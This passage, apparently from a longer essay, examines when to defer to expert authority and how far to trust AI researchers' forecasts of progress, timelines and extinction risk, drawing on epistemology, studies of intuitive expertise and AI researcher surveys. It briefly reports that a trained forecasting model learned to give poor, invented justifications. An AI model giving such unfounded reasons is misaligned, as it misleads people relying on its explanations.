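Philosophers disagree about how far such trust should go. One side holds that an authority's view should replace the listener's own reasons. This idea comes from the philosopher of law Joseph Raz. His theory of authority was first of all about when people may subject their will to someone else's. Raz held that a government or an official normally has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging each case themselves. They get that benefit only if they let the directive replace their own assessment. Raz later applied this reasoning to experts. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes him as saying that a listener must allow expert advice to "pre-empt my own assessment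 of the evidence".

Linda Zagzebski developed this into a theory of belief, which her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) summarises. Her argument has two premises:

1. After careful thought, I judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself.
2. If I weigh the authority's belief against my own reasons, I will sometimes overrule it, and my record will be worse than the authority's.

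She concludes that the authority's belief should replace the listener's other reasons. The listener is still aware of those reasons but gives them no weight, much as a driver who obeys the law at a red light does not weigh the law against being in a hurry.

A numerical example illustrates Raz's argument for premise 2. Suppose an expert gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a listener gets 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the expert will be right on 32 of those. A listener who always defers scores 80. Suppose the listener instead keeps their own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, with no skill at choosing which. They lose eight correct answers and gain three, for a score of 75.

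Jennifer Lackey defends the opposing view, that an expert's testimony is one more piece of evidence, though perhaps a very weighty one. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she compares experts to witnesses at a trial, who advise the jurors without dictating the verdict. Against Raz, she points out that a listener could match the expert's record by giving the testimony so much weight that it always prevails. A listener could do better by following the expert except when the listener knows the expert is wrong. If the listener in the example could pick eleven disagreements in which to overrule the expert and be right in eight of them, the listener's score would be 85.

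Overriding an expert helps only if the listener can tell when the expert is wrong. Augusto Kern Hexsel argues in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, and that their certainty may come from ignorance of the subject. A listener's confidence is then a poor guide to the expert's mistakes. This argument is strong for a settled science such as chemistry, where the gap in skill is wide and experts have proved reliable. It is weaker when nobody has shown that the expert predicts better than the listener.

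### Protection against a bad authority

Lackey's main objection concerns authorities who are wrong or malicious. In her example, a churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority hears the pastor say that women are morally inferior to men. Everything else the churchgoer knows about women and men makes the claim outrageous, but someone who has replaced their own reasons with the pastor's word may no longer use that knowledge, or any evidence that turns up later. If the churchgoer eventually loses faith in the pastor, they will have spent years ignoring the evidence they now need.

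Zagzebski answers with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the belief that this is too many pills more than the belief that the doctor is a good guide to health, so the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the doctor's word against other evidence. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends the view that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, but he agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because reasons that have been replaced have no weight and cannot overturn anything.

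Grundmann offers a narrower version. An expert has usually considered all the evidence a layperson has, and judged it more skilfully. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict will move away from the verdict, probably by counting something twice or weighing it badly. Grundmann therefore tells laypeople to set aside their own reasons in the expert's field, unless they have reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has strayed into another field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. They can always use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what other experts think. The patient can therefore reject the 4,000 pills because no other doctor prescribes anything like that. Grundmann admits that a patient in an isolated community, with no news of other doctors, might have to believe the prescription.

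Grundmann reverses Yudkowsky's claim. If an expert has used a listener's evidence correctly, the expert's opinion screens off that evidence, and the formula gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. A listener who weighs everything, as Lackey recommends, would then arrive at the expert's number. The two views lead to different conclusions when the expert has not used the evidence correctly. A listener who still weighs their own reasons can notice that something is wrong with the expert, which is a good reason to prefer Lackey's view as a general policy, with very heavy weight for experts who have earned it.

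Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* discusses experts who exploit trust, including a gynaecologist who assaulted patients for decades. If such a doctor says that an abusive examination is standard practice, replacement seems to require the patient to believe it. Hexsel replies that replacement applies only to what an expert sincerely believes, and that the doctor's conduct has already given the patient reason to doubt his sincerity. This reply defends the theory when the misconduct comes first and is obvious, but it is less help to someone who hears a false reassurance from an expert with a hidden motive.

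### A forecaster who gives only a number

Suppose an AI researcher announces a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036, without giving reasons, to a listener who had thought the chance was 2%. On Zagzebski's view, if the listener accepts the researcher as an authority on this question, they should move to 10%. They should have moved just as readily to 0.1% or 60% if the researcher had announced that instead, because Zagzebski holds that the reason to adopt an authority's belief does not depend on its content. Whether the listener should move therefore depends entirely on premise 1, that the researcher is more likely than the listener to be right about extinction.

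The forecast fits Grundmann's three conditions poorly. Extinction lies partly outside the researcher's field, as Gold objected in Hubinger's case. A listener who works in public health may know something relevant that the researcher does not. Informed people also read the public evidence very differently, so the evidence may permit more than one reasonable answer. Replacement would be more appropriate if the researcher were predicting the result of next month's training run.

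On Lackey's view, the listener treats the announcement as evidence and asks how much more likely the researcher would be to give such a warning if extinction were coming than if it were not. If the warning is three times as likely, the odds of extinction rise from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of just under 6%. The factor of 3 is a guess, and if the researcher gives no reasons, the listener has little to base it on except the researcher's record and motives.

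Lackey also expects an expert to be able to answer questions. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks the oncologist should not assert it, because the oncologist could not answer the patient's questions. An AI researcher who only repeats a colleague's probability has the same problem. But good explanations are an imperfect sign of good judgement. Collins's laser builders sometimes explained their own skill wrongly, and a fluent speaker may be a poor forecaster.

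Hardwig notes that bias and bad faith matter more when a layperson is listening than when experts argue with each other, because other experts can test the argument directly. When an expert gives only a number, there is no argument to test, so motives matter a great deal. If a company's chief executive would call its models safe whether or not they were, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety, however much the executive knows.

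## When expert intuition can be trusted

A listener who can't examine an expert's reasons can still ask whether the expert has had a chance to become good at that kind of judgement. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent several years working out what such a chance requires. Klein had studied the fireground commanders and admired their skill, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed, and in 2009 they published their joint conclusions as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

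Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. It grew out of research on chess masters, who recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, so good moves come to mind without much calculation. Later researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but interviewers identified the signs they used by asking about particular cases. Some of these signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

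Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, compare experts with statistical rules and expect the experts to do worse. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons, and simple formulas beat the human judges in almost every one. Kahneman read the book while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet this feeling did not weaken. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

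Kahneman and Klein concluded that each tradition was right about the people it had studied. They adopted a definition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players: skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition can therefore be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. The expert need not be able to name them.
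2. The expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Fire commanders can learn to recognise when a burning building is about to collapse, because there are usually signs beforehand. Share prices, however, already reflect whatever public information would help to predict them, so a trader can practise for decades without learning to beat the market. A situation can be regular enough to learn from even when its outcomes are uncertain. Skilled poker players lose many hands, but they make good bets and improve with practice.

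Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen in an AI lab. If a senior researcher predicts that a method will fail, and the lab then gives it little computing power, the method will probably fail, and the researcher will count the prediction as a success.

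### What confidence reveals

People can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how it feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than on how good it is, so repetitive and flimsy evidence can make someone very sure. An AI researcher who hears the same prediction about AI progress from ten colleagues may feel that ten people have confirmed it, even if all ten heard it from one source.

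Agreement among experts can be equally misleading. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company's study of its own prediction product, 15 experts judged which of two versions of a web page had done better with real customers. Their agreement with one another was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the actual results was about 0.

There is also evidence that some experts know their limits. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts in physics, biology and chemistry to predict the results of recently published experiments. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Kahneman and Klein had noticed similar self-knowledge in weather forecasters and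 engineers, who work with standard methods and clear feedback and tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Confidence is thus a useful sign of accuracy in people who already meet the two conditions, but it can't show that they meet them.

### Shanteau's list of task features

The psychologist James Shanteau had argued earlier, in *Competence in experts* (1992), that researchers disagreed about how well experts perform because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The features below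 separate the two groups.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| The judgement concerns things | The judgement concerns behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about what they are looking at |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are hard to predict |
| People accept that some mistakes will happen | People expect almost no mistakes |
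| Similar cases keep coming up | Each case is new |
| Experts find out whether they were right | Experts do not find out |
| Objective ways to analyse the problem exist | Analysis is purely subjective |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split |
| Tools that help with the decision are common | Such tools are rare |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both of Shanteau's groups because they were skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. This is hard to notice because an expert brings the same knowledge, manner and reputation to every task.

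AI researchers also make very different kinds of prediction. The next table applies the most relevant rows to three of them.

| Feature | Result of the next training run | Benchmark score a year ahead | Date or danger of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Mostly the same code, data and team | New models and methods appear during the year | Today's methods may be obsolete by then |
| Predictability | Fairly high for small runs | Good while a trend lasts | Unknown |
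| Repetition | Many small runs, few very large ones | One round a year | No earlier case |
| Feedback | Hours to weeks | A year, then a clear score | None until the event |
| Objective analysis | A measured result | A measured result, if the test is still sound | No agreed measure |
| Division into parts | Easy | Possible | Possible, but joining the parts takes judgement |

Human-level AI here means a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list to predictions of when it will arrive. They found that only one item clearly favoured the forecasters, which was that everyone expects and tolerates some errors. They couldn't decide whether such predictions are about things or about behaviour.

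*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how predictable the next training run is. Jaffe and Sherburn collected 1,173 small AI experiments and asked language models to predict each one's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. They expressed the error as a fraction of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.61. They then reran some experiments, changing only the random starting point, and found that chance alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. Up to two-thirds of the 0.61 error was therefore avoidable in principle, and the best models removed about half of the avoidable part. So the first condition holds reasonably well for small runs, although nobody gave human experts the same test.

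Trust in an expert's intuition should therefore depend more on the task than on the person. Suppose a researcher who has trained hundreds of models says that tomorrow's run will become unstable, that the best model will score 90% on a certain test next year, and that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The first claim deserves a lot of trust even without reasons. The second deserves some, and a listener could reasonably ask how the researcher's earlier forecasts turned out. Experience of training models gives very little support to the third, because it included no feedback on anything like extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a claim of the third kind, however good he is at judging how a particular change in training will affect a model.

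### Do AI researchers have good taste?

Leading AI researchers have a reputation for research taste, which includes the ability to tell which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers and wrote summaries that left out the results. One pair, for example, might be two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The task was to say which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, of which there were at least three for every pair.

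Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 of these pairs. They worked in panels of five, one for each of five topics, and most had published on their panel's topic. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues also reported that the best experts, one per topic, scored 60% overall. But they identified the best experts using scores on these same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine questions, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average, so 60% is not evidence that a few experts were especially skilled. The experts' preferences also had little in common. They agreed with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts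 toward the majority.

An AI system did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Wen and colleagues built it by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers. Its seven-pair lead could be partly luck in a sample this small, but the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 got only about half right.

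The system's success shows that the summaries contained valid cues, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition held at least in part. The experts more likely lacked the second, practice with feedback. Researchers needed 103 hours on average to carry out each idea in a related unpublished set that Wen and colleagues used. At that rate, a person would need about 300 working years to try 6,000 ideas. Reading papers is quicker, but authors seldom publish their failures.

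A follow-up supports this explanation. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs and trained a much smaller model on most of them. It scored 77.1% on pairs it had not seen, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. Versions that had to give reasons scored lower, at best about 73%, and one learned to give poor reasons, such as claiming that an idea was more recent when the text did not date it. The skill was also narrow, as the 77% model scored only 46%, about level with GPT-5, on newer results from other areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry. A model had to give the same correct answer with the two ideas in either order, so random answers would score 25%.

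Defenders of research taste can fairly object that Wen and colleagues' test left out most of what researchers do. Every idea had already appeared in a conference paper, so the experts had no chance to show that they could reject hopeless ones. They also judged other people's work from short summaries, without running any experiments.

Researchers do better when they can run experiments and see the results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's main study, 24 experts worked on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. They decided what to try, and an AI programmer ran the experiments, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip. The study compared AI models working under the same limits with the best expert on each task. These experts matched the final scores of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, using about 7% of the computing that o1 had used. The strongest of them began by measuring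 how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

By late 2026 the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had overtaken the experts. It needed less than half as much computing as they did to get the same result, though the estimate of its advantage ranged from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Human taste in designing experiments is therefore real, but AI can now match it. The tasks had clear scores and quick results, the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein would expect skill to develop.

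Nobody in these studies had to choose which problem to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers that choice by comparing more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published. The agents matched the content of those papers only 18% as well as human work did. But because this method takes the human community's choices as the standard, it can show that AI systems choose differently, not that the humans chose well.

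### More feedback than in 2012

When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, most AI experts got no feedback on their forecasts. Today companies publish benchmark scores with each new model, and someone who predicts a score can often check it within months. Forecasters can learn whether they are regularly too cautious or too bold about benchmarks, and others can see who predicts them better. Forecasters also get feedback on some of the steps towards human-level AI. For instance, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecast dates.

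That is a real improvement, and it follows advice that Armstrong and colleagues gave in 2014, to move a task towards the good column by breaking it into parts. But the number of resolved questions exaggerates how much forecasters have learned, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many unrelated ones:

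n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 questions about AI progress in one year have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, they are equivalent to about 3 independent questions. A forecaster who expected fast progress in a fast year would get most of the 100 right, but that record would be only as much evidence of good judgement as about 3 independent correct predictions.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. AI trends can change after forecasters have learned them. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the best models' efficiency in using computing power doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. Over nine months, the new pace multiplied efficiency by 8, while the old pace would have multiplied it by about 1.6. Yet the quality of the models' final results on the same tasks showed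 no clear break. What a forecaster learned about the trend would therefore have depended on which measure they followed.

Forecasters still get no feedback on the step from benchmarks to human-level AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in the leading labs' research as on small tasks with clear scores. Anyone who accepts the new date has to trust someone's judgement about that assumption, much as listeners in 2012 had to trust the judgement that enough computing power would produce AI.

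Forecasts of danger have gained the least from feedback. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can make the same predictions about next year's benchmarks and be right every time. Feedback on benchmarks may even do some harm by making experts overconfident about other questions. Kahneman thought that financial professionals and intelligence analysts become overconfident partly because their short-term judgements often succeed, while evidence of their long-term failures comes late and is hard to interpret. An AI researcher with an excellent record of predicting benchmarks could easily become just as confident in their forecasts about extinction, and so could the people who listen to them.

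## Whether experts' dates for human-level AI differ from other people's

AI researchers have never been able to find out whether their dates for human-level AI were right, so experience may have taught them little about predicting it. Their dates could therefore look much like anyone else's. A misread spreadsheet column led Armstrong and Sotala to report in 2012 that the dates were similar, and other writers have often repeated this finding.

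The spreadsheet held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected at the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the future of AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, meaning here a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the named year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He had to decide from the context whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

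Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. The full graphs for the two groups looked almost the same as each other and as a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to the dating of AI. They mentioned a common explanation for why dates about twenty years away are popular: such a date makes the predictor's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during the predictor's career. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the author's expected lifespan.

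Even with correct labels, this would have been weak evidence that experts are no more accurate than others. The graphs showed how many years ahead people predicted AI, so a twenty-year forecast counted the same whether someone made it in 1960, when it was wrong, or in 2010, when it might have been right. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1970 prediction of AI in 2050, for example, could not be in that group.

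### The column that did not mean "expert"

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, discovered that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had a column for the method behind each prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", and the other 33 did not. Sotala thought someone must have read this column as a list of experts, and he and Armstrong accepted that the finding rested on an error.

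Grace used "expert authority" to cover experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who used a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, because they had relied on their own authority in one place but not in another. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were misclassified too, including the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who was among the supposed non-experts.

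Mixing two groups makes them look more alike. If a is the share of non-experts in the "expert" group and b is the share of experts in the other, then

observed difference = true difference × (1 − a − b)

Grace counted about ten entries that were obviously doubtful. If three of the 62 and seven of the 33 were in the wrong group, the comparison would still have shown about 74% of any true difference. But Grace had other kinds of doubts about 30 entries. If a quarter of the 62 and half of the 33 were in the wrong group, it would have shown only 25%. The original comparison therefore can't establish whether experts and non-experts differed.

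Armstrong responded by sorting the predictions by who made them. He separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, from other AI researchers.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
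| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% for "others" could be a single prediction. If the groups were that small, 13 of the 35 predictions by researchers (37%) were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 8 of the 23 by everyone else (35%). The old conclusion would then hold for this range of dates, but only because AGI researchers differ from other AI researchers about as much as futurists differ from the rest. It would not hold for the most distant dates, which 17% of researchers and 30% of everyone else chose.

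AGI researchers' predicted dates are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. One likely reason is that people who think AGI is near are more inclined to work on it. They are probably also more inclined to publish a date, as MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) pointed out, so the database may lean towards early dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found a similar divide, which they reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies about whether AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. Both groups are experts, so someone who defers to experts still has to choose between them.

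The misread column does show that predictions resting on expert authority had much the same dates as predictions resting on something else, usually a model or an argument. Grace advised against drawing much from this. Whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion may be close to chance, so similar dates don't show that the reasons had no effect. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes according to whether he brings up computer hardware that day, and his reasons could have shaped it in both cases.

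The correction has not spread as widely as the error. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had repeated the original claim in their 2014 paper, two years before Grace's post. BreezyScroll, covering a later survey, still cited the 2012 work as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public, a stronger claim than the original comparison of dates could have supported.

### Surveys of AI researchers

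Surveys can avoid part of this problem by asking people who might never have volunteered a date. Many early surveys did not, because they polled participants at conferences on AGI and related subjects. MIRI considered a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie more representative. When Michie asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, the most common answer was more than 50 years. That proved correct, but it would also have been correct if such computers were thousands of years away. By the 2010s the typical answer was closer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

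The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questioned 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were told to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

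Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, showing the probability that person would give to machine intelligence by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so 13 of the 14 years of change came between the last two surveys.

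The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and good forecasters should change their minds in response to important news. Surveying more venues does not seem to have caused the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. Yet for 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Distant dates have more room to move, which explains part of the contrast. But if respondents had worked out when AI could do every task from their views about particular tasks, the two kinds of dates should have moved more closely together.

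### The same question in different words

Answers given at the same time also depended on the wording of the question, which news cannot explain. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the average forecast gave an even chance of automating all occupations by 2116, 69 years after the date for all tasks. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks.

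They also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The next table shows some of the median answers, before any curve-fitting, as published in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| What machines can do | Respondents who named a year | Respondents who named a probability |
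|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Grace and colleagues could not explain why the questions about tasks and occupations produced such different results. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about difficult jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or thought that question was about when employers would actually replace people.

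The questions asking for a year and for a probability concern the same event, so a difference in meaning can't explain why the answers differed by a factor of two. Respondents were assigned to one or the other at random, so the two groups should have had about the same knowledge. A researcher with a settled view of when machines will do every task would give matching answers to both. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no date in mind and formed one on the spot, partly from the numbers in the question. People asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, for example, may take 40 years to be a long time and 10 to be a short one.

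This weakens the case for treating a survey date as a summary of the field's tacit knowledge. Experts may know a great deal about AI, but not enough to predict the date even to within a factor of two. A single expert who names a year in an interview has also answered only one version of the question, and might have named a much later year if asked another.

The surveys are a better guide to changes in opinion. Asking for probabilities produces later dates, but people who answered in that form in 2023 still put an even chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. The wording can't account for the whole shift towards earlier dates, so researchers' opinion must have changed. This doesn't show that the new date was closer to the truth.

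### What the averages leave out

The published date also depends on how the analyst summarizes the answers. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean. This moved the 2023 survey's even-chance date from 2047 to 2073. He also found that the earlier date, for tasks, was far more widely reported than the one for occupations. He was unsure whether the median is better than the mean, but more confident that any summary should show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

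Respondents' answers about occupations were so divided that the average described few of them. In the curves fitted to individual answers, the probabilities for 2080 and for 2100 formed two large clusters, near zero and near one. Most respondents seem not to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10% said "a lot". Part of the disagreement was related to background, as people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else.

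A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that only 15% of the invited researchers responded and that those unconcerned about AI risk may have ignored the invitation. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for everyone invited, but not about beliefs about AI, which can't be looked up for the people who didn't respond.

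### Dates in 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The answers were more than a year old by then, and some were badly out of date. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but that AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

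More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
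2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between the experts' dates for 50% and 75% puts that around 2057. The forecast also relies on expert authority to define the event, which is an agreement among experts, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date.

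Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047, so it made little difference whether forecasters had expertise in AI or general skill at forecasting. The public gave a later date than both groups on a more concrete question, when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

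Experts who specialise in forecasting AI can differ from the panel much more than the superforecasters do. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, whereas the panel's date is 2050. Their milestone covers only AI research, and they had six more months of news than the panel. Even so, anyone who accepts both dates has to believe that AI good enough to replace the world's best AI researchers would need about two more decades to master other desk jobs at a reasonable cost, or that experts would take that long to agree that it had.

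## Overconfidence in expert predictions

The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed so widely about full automation that many of them must have misjudged the odds badly. Such forecasters may be overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are too extreme, or their ranges too narrow, for their actual accuracy. Wider ranges would correct this. They may instead be biased in one direction. Forecasters who always expect AI too early, for example, need to shift their ranges later.

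Suppose a researcher answers ten questions about AI with ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, and only five of them do. For a well-calibrated person answering unrelated questions, the probability of exactly k hits out of ten is

C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k ranges succeed. Adding up the probabilities for zero to five hits gives 0.0016, so a well-calibrated person would do this badly only about 0.2% of the time. Seven hits would be much weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated person gets seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, however, so five misses may amount to little more than one mistake.

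The number of hits doesn't show whether the researcher's ranges are too narrow or off-centre. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges with the right centre but only two-fifths of the proper width will catch about half the answers, and so will ranges of the proper width centred half a width too low. The missed answers fall on both sides of the narrow ranges but almost all fall above the low ones, so checking where they fall can distinguish the two faults.

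A single probability can be overconfident at either extreme, because an estimate near zero is as confident as one near 100%. Lambert's view that the chance of extinction is too low to discuss is a more confident forecast than Hubinger's "more than 10%", though it sounds calmer.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

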